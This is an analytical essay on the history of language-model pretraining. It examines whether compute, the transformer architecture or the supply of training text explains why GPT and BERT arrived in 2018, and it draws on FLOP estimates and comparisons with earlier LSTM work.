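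Researchers were spending heavily on language models, as well as on Go and translation. In December 2013, the same year as Devlin's imagined example, *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* described what its researchers believed was the largest recurrent language model ever reported. Epoch AI lists 24 processors for it. Their first goal was the lowest possible perplexity, regardless of model size or training time. Perplexity is the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts held-out text. At a perplexity of 30, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. The researchers wanted better language models for speech recognition and translation, and did not present theirs as a starting point for understanding tasks.

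The closest precedent for the 2018 runs came from Google in February 2016, three months after Dai and Le's paper. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) trained a two-layer LSTM with 8,192 units per layer on the One Billion Word Benchmark, the text that ELMo later used. The model used about 150 million of its weights on every word, more than the smaller BERT has in total. Training took three weeks on 32 graphics processors, or 672 processor-days, compared with 240 for GPT on faster chips. The model lowered the best single-model perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0.

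Jozefowicz and colleagues give no total in FLOPs, but their training times allow a rough estimate. A smaller LSTM, with 2,048 units and 9.4 million weights, took 40 minutes for each pass through the 800 million words. Its output layer, trained against a sample of 8,192 words instead of the whole vocabulary, adds as much work as another 4.2 million weights. One pass therefore takes 6 × (13.6 × 10⁶) × (8 × 10⁸), or about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, so each of the 32 processors achieved about 0.85 trillion FLOPs per second. If the largest model ran at the same rate, its three weeks of training took about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a little over half the compute used to train GPT.

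| Training run | Date | FLOPs | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name finder, Carnegie Mellon | March 2016 | 1 × 10¹⁷ | Epoch AI |
| ULMFiT | January 2018 | 1 × 10¹⁷ | Training time and an assumed chip speed, explained below |
| Dai and Le's LSTM | November 2015 | up to 1 × 10¹⁸, without the output layer | 6ND |
| BiDAF, question answering | November 2016 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | Epoch AI |
| Sentiment neuron | April 2017 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Puri and colleagues |
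| Google's largest LSTM language model | February 2016 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | Training time |
| Google translation network | September 2014 | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | Epoch AI |
| GPT | June 2018 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | OpenAI |
| BERT, smaller and larger | October 2018 | 9 × 10¹⁹ and 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 6ND |
| AlphaGo | October 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | Epoch AI |
| GNMT, translation | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | Epoch AI |

Computing power is a poor explanation for the timing at Google. By 2014 the company was using about as much as GPT needed, and by the end of 2015 about as much as BERT needed. Jozefowicz and colleagues even suggested that a good language model might help with question answering, though they did not test this.

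### Reusing Google's model

Jozefowicz and colleagues also released their trained model, so other researchers could use it without training their own for three weeks on 32 processors. As OpenAI pointed out when it released GPT, the expensive step only has to happen once. Devlin, by contrast, treats pretraining as an expense that each research team has to justify for its own result.

A team at the Allen Institute for AI did reuse Google's model to build TagLM, a forerunner of ELMo described in *Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models* (Peters, Ammar and colleagues, 2017). TagLM feeds the outputs of two frozen language models, one left-to-right and one right-to-left, into a system that labels each word, for example as part of a person's name. Google's model was the left-to-right one. For the other, the team trained its own LSTM with 2,048 units, making ten passes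 through the same text on four processors. At the rate Google's processors achieved, that would take about two days.

On a standard test of finding names, Peters and colleagues raised F1 from 90.87 without language models to 91.93, a new record, by using Google's language model and one of their own. With two of their own, one in each direction, they reached 91.62. So about 70% of the gain came from networks that a group with four processors could train in days, and the rest came from replacing one of them with Google's much larger model.

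They got no gain (90.79) from two still smaller models trained only on the task's own text. Of the published results, this is the closest to Devlin's imagined week, an experiment that uses little computing power and makes pretraining look worthless. But these models also had much less text to train on, so limited computing power doesn't fully explain the failure. The next step up still took little computing power, and it produced a gain.

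Groups that wanted to train their own model could also use a single-machine version of the code, which Jozefowicz had provided. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) reports using it to reach a perplexity of 48 with one LSTM layer and 43 with two, both better than the record of 51.3 that stood until 2016.

### GPT on the processors of 2015

Suppose that someone had handed a team in late 2015 the complete design of GPT, along with its training text and settings. How long would the run have taken? Assume eight graphics processors with a peak speed of 6 trillion FLOPs per second, roughly that of the fastest gaming cards then on sale, and the same utilisation of 0.33 that OpenAI reported. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the time in days is

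(8.2 × 10¹⁹) / (8 × 6 × 10¹² × 0.33 × 86,400) ≈ 60

Training would have taken two months instead of one. The smaller BERT would also have taken about two months, and the larger one about 195 days, or seven weeks on 32 such cards.

These figures may be too optimistic. If the processors had run at only 0.85 trillion FLOPs per second, the rate of Google's machines in 2016, training GPT would have taken about 140 days on eight of them and 35 days on 32. Cards with less memory would also have forced the team to process the text in smaller portions, which tends to lower utilisation. Still, a large company could have completed any of these runs, and a patient university group with one good machine could have trained GPT. The thought experiment is also generous in assuming that the team had a transformer, which makes better use of such chips than an LSTM does.

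The estimates also help explain the improvement from GPT to BERT. If OpenAI's figure is right, GPT and the smaller BERT used about the same amount of computation, yet the smaller BERT averaged 4.5 points more on the GLUE tasks. The larger BERT used about three times as much computation and gained another 2.5 points. So extra computation accounts for perhaps a third of the gap between GPT and the larger BERT, and something else must explain the rest. This conclusion would be weaker if Epoch AI's lower figure for GPT is right, because the smaller BERT would then have used almost five times as much computation as GPT.

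Over longer periods, computing power mattered a great deal. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, estimates that more computation contributed more to the improvement in language models than better methods did, including the transformer. Devlin takes a similar view of the years after BERT, writing in later slides that improvements, "unfortunately", seem to come mostly from more expensive models and more data. But computing power can be the largest contributor to steady progress without having crossed a threshold in 2018.

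### One run or many

Sixty days is the time for one run with settings that work, and nobody in 2015 knew those settings. A defender of Devlin's argument can say that finding them was too expensive. If a team needed 20 full-length runs to find GPT's settings, the search would take 1,200 days, more than three years, on eight 2015 cards. With 32 cards it would still take ten months.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining required too much computing power before 2018. Jozefowicz and colleagues tried many variations but did not test every combination of sizes and layers, which they said would be "extremely time consuming" on so much text. Ramachandran and colleagues pretrained only the bottom layers of their translation network for a similar reason. OpenAI listed computing requirements among GPT's drawbacks, since many earlier approaches had trained small models on a single processor. Epoch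 AI records the number of processors for some university systems from 2015 and 2016, and most of those also used just one. The GPT run would have taken 480 days on a single processor from 2015.

Researchers can learn from a training run before it finishes. Jozefowicz and colleagues compared two ways of training the output layer on a smaller model. The better method was clearly ahead after one hour, with a perplexity of 60 against 97, and still led after 34 hours, with 43.7 against 46.1. Devlin also found that BERT's way of predicting hidden words beat left-to-right prediction "almost immediately", although it took slightly longer to converge.

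OpenAI reported that GPT needed "very little tuning" and that most experiments ran on machines with four or eight processors. This suggests that finding a working method took little computing, but the evidence is limited because by 2018 OpenAI could build on other people's experience with the transformer and on its own with the sentiment neuron. Small experiments can also mislead. Jozefowicz and colleagues worked on a large dataset because, they warned, many ideas that work on small datasets fail on larger ones. The computing needed to find a working method could therefore well have delayed pretraining somewhat, especially outside the large companies. The length of the delay depends on how many long runs the search required, and nobody has published a count.

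Lack of computing power does not explain why the general recipe didn't arrive earlier, because ULMFiT needed so little. In the interview *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Jeremy Howard recalls pretraining it overnight, for eight hours on one gaming card, because his university did not have many resources. Adapting the network to film reviews then took about an hour, and training the classifier took a few minutes. Howard is unsure which card he used, and the one he suggests went on sale only after ULMFiT appeared, so he probably used an older, slower one. At an assumed peak of 11 trillion FLOPs per second and a utilisation of 0.33, eight hours of pretraining comes to about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, around a tenth of the upper estimate for Dai and Le's LSTM, even though that estimate excludes the LSTM's output layer.

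On a single 2015 card, the same run would have taken about 15 hours, so 20 full attempts would have fitted into two weeks. Howard was speaking from memory years later, but even by Manning's estimate of about one processor-day, the run would have taken only two days on the 2015 card. A graduate student with a gaming computer could have trained ULMFiT when Dai and Le published their paper.

Later researchers also made BERT-style training much cheaper. *Multi-node Bert-pretraining* (2020) describes pretraining BERT in 12 days in an academic setting, with much less expensive hardware than the companies had used. This shows that a university could train such a model in 2020, but it is weaker evidence about 2015. By 2020 researchers knew that BERT worked, and its design and settings were public, so they could concentrate on making a known procedure run faster.

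Better methods have since cut the number of operations needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 successor to GPT, at least twentyfold. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calculates that the original training run cost about $43,000. Karpathy now gets a better score on a combination of 22 tests for about $73, in just over three hours on eight modern chips. Part of the saving comes from cheaper hardware. But at the peak speed that *Compute-intensive models* gives for these chips, 989 trillion FLOPs per second, the new run used at most 8.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, while Epoch AI puts the original at 1.9 × 10²¹. The new total is about what GPT took in 2018 and not much more than Google used for its translation network in 2014.

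## Architecture: did pretraining need the transformer?

The estimate that a team in 2015 could have trained GPT in about two months assumed that the team had a transformer, but Vaswani and colleagues at Google did not publish the design until June 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*. On one view, pretraining at scale had to wait for the transformer because it could turn more text and computation into much better representations and an LSTM could not. Radford and colleagues make part of this argument when they attribute the limits of earlier work to the LSTM. *Pretraining Without Attention* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) adds that LSTM-based pretraining did not improve as much with more data and computation.

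The transformer could explain only the large jump in benchmark scores, since ULMFiT and ELMo used LSTMs. The timing of that jump fits reasonably well, because GPT came 12 months after the transformer and BERT came 16 months after it.

### Two advantages over the LSTM

In the notation of Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, an LSTM's word-by-word reading has the general form

h_l = f(h_l−1, x_l)

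where x_l is the vector for word l and h_l is the state after reading it. Suppose a story names a character at word 10, and the network has to predict the same name at word 300. The name can help only if some trace of it survives 289 updates to a state of fixed size, each of which also has to make room for a new word. In a transformer, the position that makes the prediction can draw on word 10 directly, in a single step.

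Tests on artificial problems show that this advantage in looking things up is real, but also that an LSTM is better at keeping a running tally. *xLSTM* (2024), a paper on a redesigned LSTM, includes a task where the network sees up to 256 random pairs of items and later has to supply the second item when given the first. The paper treats transformers as the gold standard for this task. But in a test of tracking whether a count was odd or even, a plain LSTM was perfect, while a transformer scored 0.03 on a scale where 0 is guessing.

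The transformer's other advantage is training speed. During pretraining the whole text is available from the start, so a network can predict word 300 from the real words 1 to 299 rather than its own earlier predictions. This lets a transformer process every position in a layer at once. An LSTM still has to process them in order, because it computes the hidden state at each word from the hidden state at the previous word. For a passage of 512 words, each LSTM layer takes 512 sequential steps.

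Graphics processors (GPUs) and TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, contain a very large number of small arithmetic units and reach peak speed only when all of them are in use. BERT's training used up to 256 passages of 512 words at a time, or 131,072 words. A transformer layer can multiply its weights by all 131,072 word vectors in one operation. An LSTM layer would have to multiply its recurrent weights by 256 vectors at a time, in 512 steps, each needing the result of the one before. Many of the arithmetic units would be idle, and the chip would have to fetch the same weights repeatedly.

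Training an LSTM on more passages at once helps, but memory limits how many passages fit. The transformer also has a drawback, because attention compares every word in a passage with every other, so doubling the passage's length quadruples the number of comparisons.

Parallel training lets a team carry out the same number of FLOPs faster on the same chips. If a transformer also learns more from each FLOP, the two speedups multiply.

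### Swapping the architecture in 2018

When Radford and colleagues replaced GPT's transformer with an LSTM, its average score on eight of the GLUE tasks fell by 5.6 points. The loss varied a great deal from task to task.

| Task | GPT | LSTM, pretrained | Transformer, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.3 | 90.5 | 84.0 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 45.4 | 30.3 | 18.9 |
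| Paraphrase, news (MRPC) | 82.3 | 83.2 | 79.4 |
| Paraphrase, Quora questions (QQP) | 70.3 | 68.1 | 65.5 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 82.0 | 71.8 | 30.9 |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 81.8 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 88.1 | 81.1 | 71.2 |
| Entailment, small dataset (RTE) | 56.0 | 54.6 | 53.8 |
| Average | 74.7 | 69.1 | 59.9 |

The pretrained LSTM was almost as good as the pretrained transformer on sentiment, which fits ULMFiT's success at classifying texts. It fell much further behind on several tasks that require comparing two sentences. On MultiNLI, which has 393,000 labelled examples, it did worse than a transformer with no pretraining.

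With an LSTM instead of a transformer, GPT's procedure would still have been general, but it would hardly have beaten existing systems. Radford and colleagues' figures give the pretrained LSTM an average of 69.1 on these eight tasks, compared with about 68 for the multi-task system that led GLUE before GPT. This is probably the best direct evidence that GPT's jump in scores needed something beyond its training procedure.

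However, the LSTM had only one layer and was much smaller than GPT. It had 2,048 units, or about 23 million weights excluding the vocabulary, if its word vectors were as long as GPT's. GPT's transformer had 85 million, so some of the performance gap must reflect size.

A second experiment from 2018 had the opposite result. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) tested whether ELMo would work as well with a different network. They compared the original two-layer LSTM with three alternatives trained on the same text: a four-layer LSTM, a six-layer transformer and a 16-layer gated convolutional network. A convolutional network combines each word with a few neighbours and covers a wider span with each layer, so like a transformer it can process all positions at once. Each language model ran in both directions. They then froze the models and fed their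 outputs into strong existing systems for four tasks, in place of GloVe word vectors.

| Word vectors from | Weights in the context layers | Perplexity | MultiNLI accuracy | Who did what to whom, F1 | Parsing, F1 | Finding names, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | – | – | 77.0 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 76 million | 39.7 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 151 million | 37.5 | 80.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
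| Transformer | 38 million | 40.7 | 79.4 | 84.1 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| Gated convolutional network | 67 million | 44.5 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

An LSTM performed best on every task, usually by a small margin. All four networks were clearly better than GloVe, so architecture mattered much less than pretraining. The transformer was faster, taking 12 milliseconds to process a 20-word sentence compared with 44 for the two-layer LSTM, and it was three times as fast on batches of 64 sentences. The researchers note that their LSTM code was less optimised than the rest, so these figures probably overstate the difference.

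Peters and colleagues chose language models of about equal skill, as measured by perplexity. Their results show that an LSTM's representations are as useful as a transformer's when both predict text equally well. They don't show how much computation each architecture needs to reach a given level, or which one improves more with further training. The transformer had nearly the same perplexity as the smaller LSTM with half as many weights, which suggests it may be more efficient. The training text was single sentences in shuffled order, so the transformer's direct access to distant words could bring little benefit.

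The MultiNLI results help reconcile the two experiments. Radford and colleagues' LSTM scored 73.7, while the four-layer LSTM of Peters and colleagues reached 80.1, less than two points behind GPT. Peters and colleagues had added a task model that used attention to match words between the two sentences. So an LSTM could learn most of what it needed for entailment from unlabelled text, but a plain LSTM had trouble using that knowledge to compare two sentences. With the transformer, researchers no longer had to build a separate comparison model for each task.

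### A gain that grows with computation

Neither experiment tested the central premise that transformers make better use of additional computation, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested it directly. It measures the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the computation needed to reach the same performance. If an LSTM needs C FLOPs to reach a given performance and a transformer needs C / f(C), the gain is f(C), which can vary with the size of the run.

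They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on the same web text and fitted a curve to the best results of each kind:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. The 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next word can't always be predicted. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as computation grows. It was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

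The small difference between these exponents compounds as computation grows. Ten times as much computation removes about 19% of the avoidable loss for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM. An LSTM does keep improving, so the premise is wrong in its strong form. But reducing the avoidable loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 100 times as much computation for an LSTM and only about 27 times as much for a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues therefore report that the transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM rises from 7.9-fold at the easier threshold to 29-fold at the harder one. They estimate a gain of about 77-fold by extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets.

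By this formula, the gain is proportional to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's computation, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. It is about 8 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and about 30 near 10¹⁸, the upper estimate for Dai and Le's LSTM. A researcher who compared the two designs in a run of a few minutes would have seen a much smaller advantage than one who trained for weeks. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers can easily overlook an improvement of this kind. Still, if someone had had a well-tuned transformer to test at the scale of the larger experiments of 2015, the advantage would have been tenfold or more and hard to miss.

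A researcher in 2015 who trained increasingly large LSTMs and extrapolated their performance would have correctly concluded that large further gains with LSTMs would be very expensive. But that extrapolation would have been a poor guide to what the same budget could achieve with transformers after 2017.

There are several reasons for caution about these numbers:

- **Size.** The transformers had at most 29 million weights and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million, far fewer than GPT. By the formula 6ND, the largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, while the fitted curve reaches the harder threshold only near 8 × 10¹⁷. If that is right, even the figure of 29 is partly an extrapolation.
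- **The LSTM.** It had a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues found that two layers did worse at every size, but the error signal travelled back through only 32 tokens, compared with up to 400 words in Dai and Le's experiments. They also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs and concede that better settings could narrow the gap.
- **The transformer.** The comparison is with a modern version. Undoing four later refinements cost a factor of only 1.33, though, so most of the gain belongs to something close to the 2017 design.
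- **The extrapolation.** A change of 25% in the gap between the exponents moves their estimate of all efficiency gains up to 2023, which they put at 3,360, to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. The 2017 figure requires a shorter extrapolation but has the same weakness.
- **The measure.** They compared prediction loss and not scores on understanding tasks.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar range using different data, the training compute that Vaswani and colleagues published for translation models. The smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, against 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for the best earlier model, a factor of 23. The larger one took 2.3 × 10¹⁹, against 1.2 × 10²¹ for a rival of similar quality, a factor of 52. Sanderson and colleagues therefore put the gain between 20 and 50. But the larger transformer's rival was an ensemble of convolutional networks,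 so the upper figure is weak evidence about LSTMs. An earlier estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, was 60.

The estimates agree better than one might expect from such different methods, and a gain of a few dozen times seems plausible for 2017. If the gain was between 20 and 77 times, an LSTM would have needed 1.6 to 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs to predict text as well as GPT. GPT trained for one month on OpenAI's eight processors. The LSTM would have taken between 20 months and more than six years on them, even if it had used them just as efficiently. Google spent about that much computation on its translation system in 2016, so the run was possible, but it was far beyond an ordinary research project. The transformer and cheap computation are therefore hard to separate as explanations, since computation was cheap enough for GPT partly because the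 transformer needed so much less of it.

### 2018 without the transformer

If nobody had invented the transformer, ULMFiT and ELMo would still have appeared, and researchers would have tried to improve on them with LSTMs or convolutional networks. Later work gives some idea of how far they could have got.

Attention itself turns out not to be essential. Wang and colleagues pretrained a network without any attention, using a state-space model. Like an LSTM, it carries a state forward, but each update is linear:

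x_k = A x_k−1 + B u_k

where u_k is the input at position k, x_k is the state, and A and B are fixed once training ends. Because nothing nonlinear happens between steps, the output at each position is just a weighted sum of the inputs so far. The weights depend only on distance, so a computer can work them out in advance and process all positions in parallel.

Wang and colleagues trained BiGS, a network without attention, to recover hidden words, as BERT does. With about 350 million weights each and the same training text, BiGS and BERT both averaged 83.3 on GLUE after 11 billion tokens and 84.8 after 29 billion. Earlier attempts without attention had done worse. A convolutional network reached only about 75% on MultiNLI, where BERT scored 82.7% after 11 billion tokens.

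The BiGS experiments also show that networks with similar prediction loss can perform differently on understanding tasks. BiGS uses a form of gating, multiplying the outputs of its forward and backward passes together. When the researchers put the same state-space layers into an ordinary transformer layout without this gating, the network predicted hidden words about equally well, but its GLUE average after 11 billion tokens was 77.2, six points lower than with gating. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured may therefore not carry over to benchmarks.

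BiGS is weaker evidence about what was possible in 2018. The method for choosing A that made such networks trainable dates from 2020 and 2021, and the researchers already had BERT's procedure to copy.

*xLSTM* better shows what the parts available in 2018 could do, because it rebuilds an LSTM one step at a time. All the models trained on 15 billion tokens, and most had about 400 million weights. A deep stack of plain LSTM layers failed almost completely, with a perplexity of 2,418. Adding residual connections, which let information skip over a layer, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, lowered it to 35.5. Wider layers like those in transformers lowered it further, to 26.0. A Llama-type transformer reached 14.25.

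With ideas that were public by 2017, an LSTM could be made deep and trainable, but it still predicted text much worse than a transformer. The plain LSTM's failure makes the problem look worse than it was, since Google had trained a good two-layer LSTM in 2016. A new form of gating then lowered the perplexity to 17.7, and a larger matrix memory lowered it to 13.5, slightly better than the transformer. In most layers of that last version, each step no longer depends on the previous output, so those layers can process the steps in parallel.

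Danieli and colleagues, at Apple, instead found a way to parallelize the training of a network much like the classic LSTM. Their procedure guesses the states at all positions, measures how far each one is from satisfying the formula h_l = f(h_l−1, x_l), and corrects them all together with Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations by repeated approximation. Three rounds of correction were enough. Each round is a linear problem, which a technique called the parallel scan solves in about log₂ L steps for a text of length L. A 512-word text therefore takes nine steps per round, or 27 in all, instead of 512.

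Researchers have used Newton's method and a parallel scan to train LSTMs with 7 billion weights, reaching perplexities comparable with those of transformers of similar size. Newton's method is centuries old and the parallel scan dates from 1986 to 1990, so the mathematics was available long before 2018. But the researchers had to simplify the LSTM to keep the calculation manageable, and they wrote special code for modern chips.

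Even with these advances, LSTM-like networks have generally not caught up with transformers. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to such methods, concludes that recurrent designs still struggle against transformers in both training and evaluation. It adds that speeding up training leaves the underlying network's faults in place. *ParaTTT* (2026) notes that M²RNN, another 2026 design, still has to process text one step at a time.

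Without the transformer, the gains of late 2018 would probably have been smaller. Part of BERT's improvement came from its training objective, and some of that might have carried over to an LSTM, but none of these experiments tested an LSTM with that objective. A large company could also have achieved part of the improvement by spending much more. Eventually another parallel design would probably have filled the transformer's role, though the evidence from BiGS and *xLSTM* suggests that this could have taken several more years.

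### Could the transformer have come sooner?

If the transformer held back the jump, the next question is what held back the transformer. It combined several existing parts, and the papers that introduced them can be dated:

| Part | What it does | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adjusts the size of each weight's updates during training | December 2014 |
| Attention | Draws on chosen words directly | September 2015 at the latest |
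| Residual connections | Let information skip over layers | 2015 to 2016 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | July 2016 |

Adam matters because transformers are hard to train with simpler methods. Gundlach and colleagues found it "nearly impossible" to scale a transformer using plain gradient descent with large batches. The date for attention comes from a paper by Rocktäschel and colleagues, who applied it to entailment. Devlin and colleagues credit layer normalisation and residual connections with allowing deep networks to train well.

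Layer normalisation was the last of these parts to arrive, 11 months before the transformer. If the transformer needed it, the design could have come at most 11 months sooner. If the follow-up work had still taken 12 to 16 months, systems like GPT and BERT could have appeared as early as July to November 2017.

After July 2016, the remaining step was to build a network from attention without the LSTM. Until then, attention had mostly been an addition to recurrent networks, and even in 2018 the leading GLUE system still combined the two. By 2017, however, researchers were already trying to replace recurrence. That year, Dauphin and colleagues published a gated convolutional language model, and Gehring and colleagues published a convolutional translation system. Both models could train on all positions in parallel. With several groups working on the same problem, an 11-month wait for this step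 does not look unusually long.

Adapting the transformer's design took up part of the year between its publication and GPT. Vaswani and colleagues had built a translation system with an encoder and a decoder. GPT used only the decoder, a variant that Liu and colleagues had presented in 2018 for generating Wikipedia articles. In August 2018, Peters and colleagues still believed they had built the first competitive transformer language model, though they knew that OpenAI had trained one at the same time.

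The 11-month bound assumes that a transformer needed layer normalisation. None of these experiments trained a transformer without any normalisation, so it is unclear whether a careful team could have done so. If they could, all the parts were available by about the end of 2015, but nobody put them together until June 2017.

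## Text: was there enough of it, and of the right kind?

Pretraining also needs text, and a shortage of it would have held back any network, whatever the hardware. ULMFiT, ELMo, GPT and BERT used four sources between them: WikiText-103, the One Billion Word Benchmark, BookCorpus (also spelled BooksCorpus) and English Wikipedia. The table adds two that they could have used: Gigaword, a licensed collection of news articles, and Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. GloVe had already used both to train word vectors by 2014.

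| Corpus | Available | Size | Order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | From 2001, growing since | 2.5 billion words in BERT's 2018 version | Whole articles |
| Gigaword | From 2003 | About 4 billion words in the 2011 edition | Whole articles |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | December 2013 | 0.8 billion words | Single sentences, shuffled |
| Common Crawl | By 2014 | 42 billion tokens in one of GloVe's samples | Whole pages |
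| BookCorpus | June 2015 | 985 million words | Whole books |
| WikiText-103 | September 2016 | 103 million words | Whole articles |

The newest of these, WikiText-103, came out 16 months before ULMFiT. Merity, Xiong and colleagues built it for *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) because the usual test for language models, the Penn Treebank, had only 930,000 training words, all in lower case and without punctuation. They took the 28,595 Wikipedia articles that editors had rated "Good" or "Featured" and removed lists and leftover markup. They wrote that larger collections either had restrictive licences or presented their sentences in random order, and concluded that no other free dataset let a model learn from distant context.

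That claim seems too strong, because BookCorpus was 15 months old by then. Zhu, Kiros and colleagues had collected it for *Aligning Books and Movies* (2015), a computer vision project that matched scenes in films with passages in the novels they were based on. To train a network to judge whether two sentences were similar, they gathered free books from the web, each with more than 20,000 words. Its origin in another field may have made the collection less visible to language model builders. There were also legal reasons to avoid it, though OpenAI and Google still used it. A later audit, *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), lists copyright violations among its problems.

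Researchers could also have extracted their own text from Wikipedia. Merity and colleagues call this "nontrivial", because the articles are full of codes for dates, unit conversions and the like, but one person could do it. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Howard recalls that he "redid the whole thing" himself because he disliked how the existing Wikipedia dataset replaced rare words with a marker. WikiText-103 saved people work, but its release does not seem to have been necessary for ULMFiT.

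### Shuffled sentences and whole passages

The amount of text would be a misleading measure if most of it was in a form that taught networks little. When an article repeats a person's name two paragraphs later, training rewards a network for remembering it. Shuffling the sentences of a corpus separates the two mentions, so a network gains nothing from remembering text before the current sentence. Sentences in the One Billion Word Benchmark, which is shuffled this way, average about 27 words, so a typical word has only a dozen or two words of context before it.

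*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* uses text from a 2011 translation workshop, whose organisers had already randomised the sentence order. The paper warns that the data is "not useful" for studying context that crosses sentence boundaries.

Merity and colleagues' results give some idea of how much distant words help prediction. They added a mechanism to an LSTM that let it copy any of the previous 100 words as its prediction. On a two-million-word sample of their Wikipedia articles, this lowered perplexity from 100.9 to 80.8, with the largest gains on rare words. In one example from the Penn Treebank, the network completed "Mr. Rosenthal" by pointing to a mention 65 words earlier. Most language models of the time sent the error signal back through only 35 words. Some of the improvement must come from copying words within the same sentence,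 so the figures overstate the value of long passages.

Devlin and colleagues call it "critical" to train BERT on whole documents rather than shuffled sentences, and BERT's second training task depends on the documents being whole. But the passages did not have to be very long. To save time, the team used 128-token passages for 90% of the training steps and 512-token passages for the rest.

Peters and colleagues pretrained ELMo on the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose sentences are shuffled, which shows that a general method didn't need whole passages. The benchmark had been public for about four years when ELMo appeared, and intact passages were also available to anyone who wanted them.

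### How many words it takes

ULMFiT was pretrained on 103 million words, about an eighth of the text in the One Billion Word Benchmark, which had been available since 2013. BERT processed about 130 billion words in pretraining by making about 40 passes through a collection of 3.3 billion. Devlin and colleagues could have used new text throughout by drawing on Common Crawl, but they chose to repeat a smaller, cleaner collection.

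Devlin reports in his slides that RoBERTa, a 2019 retraining of BERT by the University of Washington and Facebook, gained from more passes over the same text and also from more text. T5, a Google model from the same year, trained on 120 billion words of cleaned Common Crawl. Both models improved on a method that already worked with less text.

The extra text probably doesn't explain much of the jump from GPT to BERT. The left-to-right version of the smaller BERT, which was close to GPT but trained on four times as much text, did no better than GPT on MultiNLI. However, the two scores come from different portions of the test data and the training settings differed, so the comparison could hide a small benefit. MultiNLI also has many labelled examples, which may make up for having less unlabelled text.

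In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) compared the standard RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, with versions trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. At each of the smaller sizes they used the three best of 10 to 25 training runs, so bad settings are unlikely to explain poor results.

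They probed these networks by freezing each one and training a small classifier on its vectors to predict a property of a word or phrase, such as part of speech. To test grammar, they used 67 sets of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable, and checked whether the network gave that sentence the higher probability. They also fine-tuned the networks on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE.

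| Skill | When it improves |
|---|---|
| Agreement, as between a subject and its verb | Nearly all between 1 and 10 million words |
| Grammatical structure, by probing | 90% of the gain by about 10 million |
| Long-distance links, as between "what" and "bought" in "What did she say he bought?" | 90% of the gain between 1 and 100 million |
| Aspects of meaning, by probing | Still rising slightly after 100 million |
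| Working out what a pronoun refers to from common sense | Mainly between 1 and 30 billion |
| SuperGLUE tasks | Fastest above 1 billion on most tasks, with little sign of levelling off at 30 billion |

The networks trained on 100 million words came within 9 percentage points of human accuracy on the sentence pairs. Training on 30 billion words added only 6 points. The networks never learned some distinctions, such as the one between "Nobody ate more than two cookies", which is fine, and "Nobody ate at least two cookies", which is odd.

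Zhang and colleagues infer that knowledge of grammar is probably necessary for understanding tasks but that something else, including common sense, drives the later gains. The claim about grammar is well supported. The exact amounts in the last two rows are less certain, because the researchers had no network trained on between 1 and 30 billion words and had to draw a curve across the gap. The largest network had also trained on news and web pages, so the kind of text changed along with the quantity. The researchers also picked the five SuperGLUE tasks because they expected scores to vary at these scales.

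These results fit the order of events in 2018 fairly well. ULMFiT classified texts after pretraining on about 100 million words, while BERT greatly improved results on entailment and question answering after pretraining on billions. Even if a large improvement did require several billion words, a team in 2015 could have found them. BookCorpus and Wikipedia were available, though Wikipedia was somewhat smaller, and a group that could pay for a licence could have added Gigaword.

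### Had earlier researchers chosen the wrong text?

In the interview, Howard says that Dai, and later McCann, came close to ULMFiT but missed that "the thing you pre train on has to be a general purpose corpus". On this view, researchers had plenty of text but pretrained on the wrong kind. Howard and Ruder (2018) also say in *Introducing state of the art text classification with universal language models* that any large and reasonably general collection can produce a language model that suits many tasks.

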